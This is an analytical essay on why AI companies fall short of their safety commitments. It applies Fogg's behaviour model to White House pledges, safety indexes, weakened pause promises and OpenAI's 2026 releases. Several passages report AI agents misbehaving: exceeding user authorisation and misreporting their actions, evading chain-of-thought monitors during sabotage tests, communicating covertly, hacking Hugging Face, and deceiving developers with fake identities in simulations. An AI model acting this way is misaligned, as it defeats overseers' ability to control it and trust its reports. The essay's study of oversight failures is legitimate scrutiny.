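An engineer who tells an interviewer "I wanted to run the test but had no say over the date" may be telling the truth, but the explanation is also flattering. Interviews with engineers can't establish Jay's claim that the Manchester findings are "not a story about bad companies or bad engineers", because people may understate their own reluctance or not notice it.

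Some people seem not to want the authority they lack. Many of the ethics staff in *Minimum Viable Ethics* saw their role as providing information and did not think they should make the final decision. One was frustrated that product teams compromised ethics to move faster, but said that leaving the decision to product managers was "the right way for it to be done". This may be a sincere view about who understands the whole product, but it is also a comfortable one to hold. *Excuses, excuses*, a philosophical article, argues that the market has allowed AI developers to be unthinking about their responsibilities and that this is morally unjustifiable.

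Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviews may understate the problem if the people with the worst experiences were the least free to talk, or overstate it if those with a grievance were the most eager. Most interviewees in the 2023 and 2024 studies also worked in AI ethics, so they probably cared more about it than an average engineer does.

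The manager's account of the same decision would help, but the closest available is an interview in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* with a director who said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and had never noticed an ethical issue close to a launch or after one. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms, so managers' accounts can be as self-serving as engineers'.

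The Manchester researchers plan a larger survey, which could show how many engineers feel this way but not whether they would act if they could. A company could find out by giving engineers the right to postpone a release by two days, with no effect on their performance reviews, and counting how often they used it when a test was unfinished. If they rarely did, their own reluctance was probably part of the problem.

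## What companies promised and what they published

Engineers and ethics staff can describe how a safety check fails, but they rarely name the company or the promise. The companies that build the most powerful models have made their promises publicly, and some evidence of whether they kept them is also public.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first was to have both staff and outsiders red-team models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The sixth was to report publicly on what the models could do and how safe they were. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies on their record.

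They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company red-teams with outsiders or reports its safety evaluations. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

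The average was 52%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple bottom with 13%, while IBM, where Lee and colleagues interviewed developers of AI agents, scored 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The full paper also gives 22.9%, which can't be right. The other five companies earned at most two of the three points each, so the average could not exceed 21%.)

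These scores measure disclosure. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, and gave a zero whenever they found no adequate document. A company that guards its weights but publishes nothing about it therefore gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more.

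High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because their models produced neither. All 16 earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces. A company that wants to sell a model will describe what the model can do whether or not it has promised to, so in Fogg's terms the companies already had the motivation.

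### Undisclosed or undone

Seven of the eight commitments did not require a company to publish anything. If there is no document about red-teaming, the company may have done the work and kept it private. The sixth commitment, on public reporting, did require publication. A company that tests a new model thoroughly but never reports the results has broken that commitment, even though it has kept the first.

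Suppose two companies each leave a biological-misuse test out of a system card, and so would both score zero for reporting it. At the first company, specialists spent two weeks on the test, but a lawyer removed the result. Somebody there did not want to publish, which is a problem of motivation that better testing software would not fix. The second company lacked the ability to test because its only specialist resigned in March and nobody replaced them. A reminder to run the test would not help.

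### OpenAI's testers in April 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety-testing its models from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the story, attributes it to eight people familiar with the matter, who said tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, whose title quotes a current tester, adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, while some now had less than a week.

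OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests. When the publication Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson referred it to the company's newly updated safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

Fogg's model fits the testers' situation well. They had a prompt, since the company had given them a model to test, and at least one of them clearly cared about the result. But they lacked time, so their ability to run a long test was low. OpenAI's reply is also about ability, but implies that it has increased. If software can now do in two days what used to take people two months, the test has become easier and the shorter schedule does no harm.

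The number of days fits both accounts, so choosing between them depends on whether the shorter tests looked for the same dangers as thoroughly. The newspaper's eight sources thought they did not. Eight people are harder to dismiss than one, but they were anonymous and some may have had grievances. Both accounts could also be partly right if software sped up the routine tests while people lost the time they needed to invent new attacks.

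It is less clear that OpenAI broke a promise. The White House commitment required red-teaming but did not say how much, an omission that Wang and colleagues criticise. OpenAI earned all three of their red-teaming points, and cutting testing from six months to six days would not by itself have lowered that score. One of the five points it missed was for showing that it gave its trust and safety teams adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Those teams are not necessarily the people who test new models, but this indicator is closer to the testers' complaint than the red-teaming ones are.

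Low ability applies only to the testers, who did not choose the release date. The executives who chose it could have postponed it, so their ability was high. In Fogg's terms, the most likely explanation is that they wanted an early launch more than a long test. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), Semafor's account, describes campaigners' fears of this sort of race. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune (2025) that companies have an incentive to beat competitors to a release even if they have the best intentions. If he is right, an executive's motivation to allow more time depends partly on what other companies are about to do. Fogg's model can record the result as low motivation, but it does not account for the rivals' influence.

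A former employee told Obsolete that safety work at OpenAI was so compartmentalised that they "could never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it. This is only one person's account, but it shows why a published commitment is not a prompt in Fogg's sense. A promise on a company's website can't remind an engineer to act if they don't know it applies to their work.

OpenAI published the new version of its framework on 15 April, four days after the newspaper story. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The timing is probably a coincidence, since a company is unlikely to draft such a document in four days. Still, the change removed a category from the risks that the framework required OpenAI to track. A tester who had no time to measure how persuasive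 a model was would therefore no longer be skipping work the company had promised.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Within days, people with free accounts could use it. Google published a model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release, and outside experts complained that the card gave too little detail about safety.

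The relevant White House commitment calls for public reports on significant new models but sets no deadline. Tulsee Doshi, who led product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the release was experimental. Doshi said Google had already tested and red-teamed the model and would publish the card when the model became generally available. It did so in June, two months after Google published the card. Google therefore met its own rule, but its critics' rule required the card three weeks sooner.

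In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a second set of promises, which it and 15 other companies had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The companies had promised, among other things, to be open about how they carry out their safety commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

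If Doshi's account is accurate, Google had already tested the model, so the question is why it had not published the results. Lack of ability is an unlikely reason, because a company of Google's size can write up finished tests in three weeks. Low motivation is possible, since few customers choose a model for its safety report. But the best explanation may be the lack of a prompt. Google's process tied the card to general availability, so an "experimental" release did not trigger publication, however many people could use the model. A simple remedy would be to tie the card to the first day the public can use a model.

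This diagnosis relies on a label that Google itself chose. By deciding what counted as a full release, the company also decided when its promise was due, a control that engineers usually don't have over their own deadlines.

The episode also shows how much a score can depend on its date. Anyone who checked for a report on 10 April would have found nothing and might have suspected that Google had skipped its tests. A week later they would have found a card. The earlier lack of a card was weak evidence that Google had done no testing, and the card was so thin that it was equally weak evidence that the testing had been good.

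### The 2026 safety index

In July 2026 an NPR station carried WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a short item about the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index reviews nine leading companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute's staff relied mainly on public documents and also sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered, and the institute averaged their grades.

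The table gives each company's overall score (4.0 is an A) and its grades in three of the six areas. The risk assessment grade covers tests a company has carried out, not tests it has promised.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
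| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The first three companies are well ahead of the others, but the reviewers found large gaps in their testing too. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help people cause harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

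For the White House scores, Wang and colleagues asked whether companies had documented what they promised in 2023, while the institute's reviewers judged whether current practice was good enough. Comparing the two sets of results therefore can't show a decline, and OpenAI's 83% from Wang and colleagues and 2.28 from the institute could both be fair.

The institute says that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Its scores can therefore be too low for a secretive company and too high for a dishonest one. Candor can also count against a company. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how the timing of its external testing related to internal use of the model, and it admitted that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers cited this as a weakness, though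 other companies may have done the same without saying so. Managers who notice this have a reason to leave such details out of the next survey.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long argued for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls. These objections matter more for the grades, which are matters of judgment, than for the finding that made the news, which anyone can check by comparing an old safety framework with a new one.

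### Who sets the testers' time?

The index also summarises who makes decisions under five companies' frameworks. The next table shows these arrangements as of early June 2026. The trust in Anthropic's row is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside ordinary management that helps oversee the company.

| Company | Who approves a release | Who oversees the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust, whose approval is needed if a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role |
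| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by a safety group | A board committee, which can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | The "appropriate governance function", with no single role named | No board committee named |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer | The board, with no stated power over releases |
| xAI | Not stated | Nobody named |

OpenAI's leaders can reject the safety group's recommendations. Under Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks, an executive who approves releases is also responsible for the testers' resources. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", and Meta's Chief AI Officer must ensure that the director who runs risk assessment has enough people, money and computing power.

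That arrangement helps because the executive who hears that the testers need another week can grant it. But the same executive may have caused the shortage of time, as the engineer's manager did by setting a Friday release.

The word "sufficient" doesn't help the testers much either. If a framework promised them at least ten working days with the final version of a model, they could cite that promise when they got less time, and outsiders could check whether the developer had kept it.

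### Four weaker promises to pause

The institute made headlines by reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold.

Anthropic's change is the clearest. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development or delay new models whenever its safety measures fell behind. A substantially different version replaced it on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company now says it will delay as needed only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

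The other changes are less stark. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards based on the risks other developers' models already pose. OpenAI may do so only if the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, if it acknowledges the change publicly, and if its safeguards remain more protective than the other developers'. The framework still calls for a halt to development at the highest level of danger. One reviewer said Meta had backslid on its pause commitments and Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

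Google DeepMind may have committed to less than this suggests. In version 2.0 of its framework, it wrote that its response to a dangerous model "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold", so it would break no promise by continuing. Anthropic made a firmer promise in 2023 and so had more to take back. Comparing the two companies this way is a little unfair to Anthropic, and companies may conclude that vague promises are safer.

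Anthropic has explained itself more fully than the others. It argues that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, so strict measures by one company regardless of what its rivals do could be counterproductive. According to Firstpost, it also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business".

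In Fogg's model, these explanations all describe low motivation. Anthropic could still pause, and its own test results would presumably prompt it to consider doing so, but it no longer wants to if its rivals carry on. The explanations differ on whether an agreement that made its competitors stop at the same time would change this. Such an agreement should make Anthropic willing to pause again if the company's argument is sincere, but if Khlaaf is right, Anthropic would look for a way out of that agreement too.

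This remains untested. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But the institute notes that each wants other well-resourced companies, including those in China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. None has offered to pause first, and the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it.

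### Closing the gap by changing the promise

Suppose a company promises to pause if a model crosses a threshold before adequate safeguards are ready. In May a model does so, and the company releases it anyway. This breaks the promise. But if the company had changed its policy in February to let it continue whenever a rival was close behind, the same release could comply. The gap between promise and practice could therefore close without anyone at the company acting differently in May.

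Fogg's model treats the behaviour to be explained as already fixed, so it doesn't account for companies changing their own commitments. A company that finds its commitment too expensive can amend it, whereas a patient who gives up on flossing can't change the dentist's advice. The executives who would have to keep the promise often approve the new wording themselves. Amending a commitment differs from decoupling, in which daily work departs from a formal policy that stays in place, so the original promise can still be compared with practice.

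A company can have good reasons to revise a safety policy. Anthropic wrote its first version before anyone had much experience with such documents, and it says that risk governance in a fast-changing field should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". The new policy drops the promise that could have hurt the company most, but it also requires Anthropic to publish risk reports every three to six months and commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. These duties are useful because their schedule gives someone a regular prompt. But the outside review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the outcome was safe.

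Anthropic has at least made its changes openly, unlike the companies whose undisclosed edits *Silent Revision* tracked. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The company's website offers a marked-up comparison with the previous text for most versions but lists none for version 3.0, perhaps because so much of the text was new. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, though a developer can meet this requirement and still weaken its commitments.

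Anthropic's openness did not satisfy everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it has broken its commitments, and that some no longer place much trust in any AI company's safety promises. Whether they are right depends on what the 2023 policy promised. If Anthropic promised only to follow whichever policy was in force, it kept its word by changing the policy first. But people who joined or supported the company because of its pledge to pause could reasonably have expected that pledge to apply even when it became inconvenient.

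A study measuring the gap should choose in advance which version of a company's commitments to use. If it checked each company against its latest policy, it would record an improvement every time a company weakened a promise it was failing to keep. Wang and colleagues avoided this by scoring every company against the 2023 wording. An investigator looking into one skipped test could similarly use the framework that was in force when the company began developing the model, and treat any later change as a separate decision with its own date and author.

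## OpenAI in September 2026: an alleged omission and a cancelled release

On 14 September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released its newest models without publishing risk assessments that its most recent framework committed it to. Two weeks later OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did badly in safety tests. OpenAI therefore gave up a valuable launch but, if the Midas Project is right, failed to publish a few conclusions that would have taken little time to write. This suggests that expense is not the only reason AI companies skip safety work.

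### What OpenAI promised

SB 53, the California law that took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and then follow it. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Before deploying a new model, developers must also publish a transparency report that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, according to the website TensorFeed. The state's Attorney General enforces the law, and a violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

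OpenAI wrote OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, to meet these duties. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For all of these except manipulation, OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing risk. Four passages bear on the dispute:

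- OpenAI estimates risks using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable".
- It reviews the tiers for each danger when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
- It documents the results of its assessment in a model report, which it equates with the transparency report in California's law.
- It also publishes "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" at launch.

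Forlini describes this as a promise to assign every model a tier for each danger. The wording is looser, and OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. OpenAI does not explicitly promise to publish a tier for every model, but a reader could reasonably expect one, since the results are supposed to go into a report that the law requires OpenAI to publish.

### What OpenAI published

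Forlini found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full release in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework instead. According to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI did publish a lot of relevant test results. On 1 September it promised to describe its safety and alignment testing in Astra's system card, and two days later it did. (Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend.) The contents list of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether Astra obeys restrictions, deceives users or communicates with other agents when it shouldn't. The UK's AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research also contributed tests.

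OpenAI monitors its models for signs of misbehaviour in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in this reasoning. When testers told Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

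In the card, OpenAI does not assign Astra a tier based on these results. Under the May framework, a model in the second tier for loss of control can "reliably" evade detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. Astra did so "sometimes", under adversarial conditions, so a reader can't tell which tier OpenAI would choose. The tier for cyberattacks is much easier to guess. OpenAI says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance, which is almost the same as its description of the top tier.

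OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices aligned with specific legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) had described the relationship between the two documents in much the same way in May, so this explanation predates the allegation.

The two sides had argued over a similar issue in February. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI called the relevant wording ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me", as Fortune (2026) reported. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

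Anyone can check that these cards omit the tiers. No public ruling appears to have addressed the allegation that this omission broke the law. OpenAI's change log for the Astra card lists six revisions between 9 and 29 September, none of which adds a tier. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that in November OpenAI rated its next Astra model, GPT-6.2, for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, which are again the categories of the Preparedness Framework.

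### Why the tiers might be missing

Three diagnoses are possible under Fogg's model. None of the sources applies the model to OpenAI, and there is little evidence about what happened inside the company.

Low ability could explain the missing tier for loss of control. In its comments on OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology says that metrics for loss of control do not yet exist. If OpenAI's staff couldn't agree on what Astra's results meant, they may have had no tier to publish. But low ability does not explain the missing cyber tier. OpenAI had already run the tests and published its conclusion under a different name, so adding the tier would have taken one sentence. OpenAI also doesn't lack tests in general. The Future of Life Institute ranked it first of nine companies for risk assessment in July, partly because of its broad set of evaluations.

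A missing prompt is more plausible at first. OpenAI's staff had an established way of writing system cards, based on the Preparedness Framework, and perhaps nobody added the new tiers to the list of what a card should contain. The May framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in the United States but names no person who must choose a tier or put it in the card.

The allegation then served as a very public prompt. OpenAI revised the card on 22 and 29 September without adding tiers, so forgetfulness can't explain why they were still missing. By then the company must have either believed it had no obligation to publish tiers or preferred not to.

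Low motivation is therefore the best fit among Fogg's factors after 14 September, but it could describe either a lawyer who sees no reason to add anything because they think the card already complies, or an executive who wants to keep the tier out for fear of the headline "OpenAI admits loss-of-control risk". Fear of bad news is a weaker explanation than it looks, because OpenAI had just given Astra its worst possible cyber rating and admitted that the model was harder to monitor.

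### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). It had planned to launch the model in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within what a user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

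An agent with both faults is worse than an agent with only one. If it deletes files it was not asked to touch, its user can restore them only if the agent reports deleting them.

OpenAI disclosed no scores in the coverage of its decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the company had not publicly defined its terms either. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but noted that the released information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

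The cancellation came after a difficult summer for OpenAI. On 21 July it revealed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns on OpenAI's governance, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate. Goryachev (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released* that on 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its top cyber rating. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks later. On 27 September, news came out that it had also halted the training of its latest models.

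After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had also begun requiring Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them internally. Under this rule, a model is held back until somebody approves it, instead of going ahead unless somebody objects. In Fogg's terms, this makes stopping much easier. Public accounts do not establish whether one of these tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, or whether executives weighed the results case by case.

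OpenAI still had a lot to lose by cancelling the release. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the news came out a day before DevDay, OpenAI's annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

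The loss was also limited. OpenAI kept the underlying model and said it would build later versions on it. On 26 October it published safety results for a sibling model in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and on 17 November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra. The cancelled release had been planned for October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra. But executives could not have been sure in September that the delay would be so short.

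The table compares the two events. The entries about costs and staff roles are partly inferences.

| | Missing risk tiers | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Action needed | Choose a tier and publish it | Stop a planned launch |
| Who had to act | Probably the staff who write system cards, with lawyers | Whoever approves releases |
| Cost of acting | Little time, but possible bad publicity | A major launch and some customers |
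| Prompt | None known before the allegation | Poor results on two tests |
| Who could decide | No named person | OpenAI's leaders, whose decision a board committee could reverse |

If Fogg's model is right, either the people who cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra were highly motivated, or the new procedures made cancelling the release easier than it looks from outside.

### Testing, publishing and acting

Different people are usually responsible for testing a model, publishing the results and acting on them, so a company can do well at one and badly at another. One obstacle specific to publishing is that somebody has to decide what a result means and accept that journalists, rivals and regulators will read it.

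OpenAI ran many tests on GPT-6 Astra and acted on some of the results, for example by adding a system that monitors the model for misbehaviour when customers use it. The alleged failure is that OpenAI did not publish a tier for Astra. If the company chose a tier but kept it private, the missing behaviour is publication. If it never chose one, it did not finish the assessment.

OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra and acted on the results but published very little. It may not have promised more, since its framework commits it to publish details "when a model launches" and this one never launched. Cancelling a launch therefore also removes the main occasion for explaining the decision. This is a gap in the framework, because the results that lead a company to cancel a release are probably the ones outsiders could learn most from.

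Outside testing can separate the three further. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading the screening for dangerous orders. Variants with the full safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every such request. SecureBio published its account on 2 December, about two weeks after the launch. Because an outside group did the testing and some of the publishing, OpenAI had to do only the part that needed control of the model. This was also an easier case than GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI could fix the problem without giving up the launch.

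### Other explanations

**Legal interpretation** explains the missing tiers well, because OpenAI left them out of three releases and its account of how the two frameworks relate hardly changed between May and September. Under the same framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high, and SB 53 requires it to follow that rule. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have been a matter of compliance, although OpenAI reportedly cited test results and safety standards, not the law.

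**Reputation** is a better explanation for the cancellation than for the omission. Two months after its agents hacked another company, OpenAI had good reason not to sell an agent that was more likely to exceed its instructions and less likely to admit it. But the same concern would also have given OpenAI a reason to publish a reassuring assessment of the risk of losing control of its AI, though perhaps the assessment would not have been reassuring.

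Jackson doubts that OpenAI cancelled the model to make its technology sound powerful, though some people will suspect this. Jackson's reason is that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems and OpenAI would have noticed.

Public pressure was strong. In a letter dated 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) demanded to know how OpenAI had failed to notice its agents posting nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites. On the same day, OpenAI backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments, and appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to its nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, says the appointment looked more like public relations than good governance. Pressure did not make OpenAI stop every release, however. It had launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after the Hugging Face incident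 became public.

OpenAI's own explanation is severity, which fits the timing. The company released GPT-6 Astra, which scored better than its predecessor on most of the alignment tests OpenAI highlighted, but did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests.

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2, even though it disclosed that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported their work. This resembles one of the faults that OpenAI gave as a reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The cancelled model may have been much worse, or its tendency to exceed its authority may have been decisive. OpenAI may also have been less strict in November. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right without the September scores.

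There is also a commercial explanation. Customers don't want an agent that does things they never asked for and then misreports them, especially if its main selling point is that it works without supervision. IBM's developers mostly ranked risks by their effect on the product, and OpenAI's executives may have done the same. A missing tier doesn't affect the product, so the same commercial motive could explain both the expensive cancellation and the omission.

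### What two events can't settle

The two events differ in the behaviour, the people, the cost, the law and the amount of publicity, and any of these could explain the different outcomes. The events were also not independent. The cancellation came two weeks after the allegation, and OpenAI's leaders knew about the allegation when they decided to cancel the release.

The public is also more likely to hear about a cancelled flagship model than about one released despite similarly poor results that the company did not publish. If OpenAI had released an earlier model this way, the cancellation would look more typical of the company than it was.

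OpenAI's own records could separate the explanations. The most useful would be:

- **The written justification for releasing GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI commits itself to documenting why a model's remaining risks are acceptable. If that document gives a tier for loss of control, the company made the assessment and did not publish it. If there is no tier, the problem arose earlier.
- **Legal advice from before the first release in June.** A memo concluding that system cards need no tiers would support the legal explanation. A memo that first appeared after 14 September would look more like an excuse.
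- **Drafts and checklists for the system cards.** A deleted paragraph would point to motivation, while a checklist that never mentioned tiers would point to a missing prompt.
- **The pass marks for the two tests that GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on, and the date OpenAI set them.** A limit fixed in August would support severity as the reason. If OpenAI had no limit until it saw the results, other considerations had more room to influence the decision.
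- **Scores on the same tests for models that OpenAI did release.** These would show whether it treated similar results alike when there was less publicity.
- **Minutes of the meeting that stopped the launch.** If most of the discussion was about customers or the press, Jain's explanation would be incomplete.

Minutes and memos can be self-serving too, because people who expect an investigation write with it in mind. The dated pass marks and scores would be harder to adjust afterwards. Two outside organisations, the evaluation group METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, have had some access to OpenAI's systems and examined its agents' unauthorised activity. But Blumenthal asked in his letter whether OpenAI had withheld information from them and why it had provided data for only a limited period.

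### Who should decide?

Several commentators praised the cancellation but objected to leaving the decision to OpenAI. Jackson argues that relying on a private company to judge whether each new model is safe is "negligent and naive", because companies have strong financial incentives to release. A rival that trails OpenAI has even more reason to ignore a bad result. Barez wants independent oversight of such decisions, and Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wants clear, government-led regulation.

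OpenAI takes a similar position in its proposals for a federal law. It argues that decisions about managing the risks of frontier AI should be made through representative government, "not by private companies acting alone". This makes the dispute over the tiers more embarrassing, because SB 53 only requires OpenAI to follow its own rules, which is much less demanding than letting a government veto a release.

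OpenAI's nonprofit could in principle act as a check on the for-profit company, but according to *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain also sees warning signs that the nonprofit's oversight is less independent than it should be. Both are campaigning against OpenAI's current arrangements, but the overlap between the boards is easy to verify.

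An outside regulator would not have changed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI cancelled the release itself. A regulator could matter more for models that companies want to release. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which customers could already use, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so the result may overstate what it would do elsewhere. A regulator with the power to stop releases would have needed the test results before the launch, and would have had to decide how much weight to give that doubt.

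## Why an organisation does not behave like one person

Fogg's model assumes that a person has one set of motives, decides at one moment, and has only their own promise to keep. These assumptions are reasonable for someone who means to floss, but none of them is safe to make about a company that has promised to test an AI model.

A promised test usually involves several people. One reserves computing power, another supplies the version of the model that the company will release, and a third runs the test. The engineer may want to find flaws, the product manager to launch on time, and the lawyer to keep an awkward result from being published. Much depends on who has the right to decide, as the engineers in the Manchester study found, so averaging these people's motives would not give the company's motivation.

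An organisation also has no single moment of action. An executive may fix the release date in June, and a manager may cut the testing budget in July. Little is left to decide by the time the engineer gets a reminder in September, yet an analysis using Fogg's model would focus on that moment. The people who made the promise may have left by then. If they are still there, they may have the power to rewrite it, as several companies have done with their pledges to pause.

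### Five people who are each 90% reliable

Suppose a test needs five people, and each does their part with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The test happens only if all five act, so its probability is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The company would miss about four tests in ten, even though each person is reliable.

An investigator who applied Fogg's model to each of the five people would find little wrong with any of them. In 80% of the failures, only one of the five did not do their part. It would tend to be a different person each time, so retraining whoever failed last would not help much.

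The next table shows how the result changes with the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Chance that the test happens |
|---|---|
| All five must act, each with probability 0.9 | 59% |
| All five must act, but one is now certain to | 66% |
| All five must act, each with probability 0.95 | 77% |
| Only three people must act, each with probability 0.9 | 73% |
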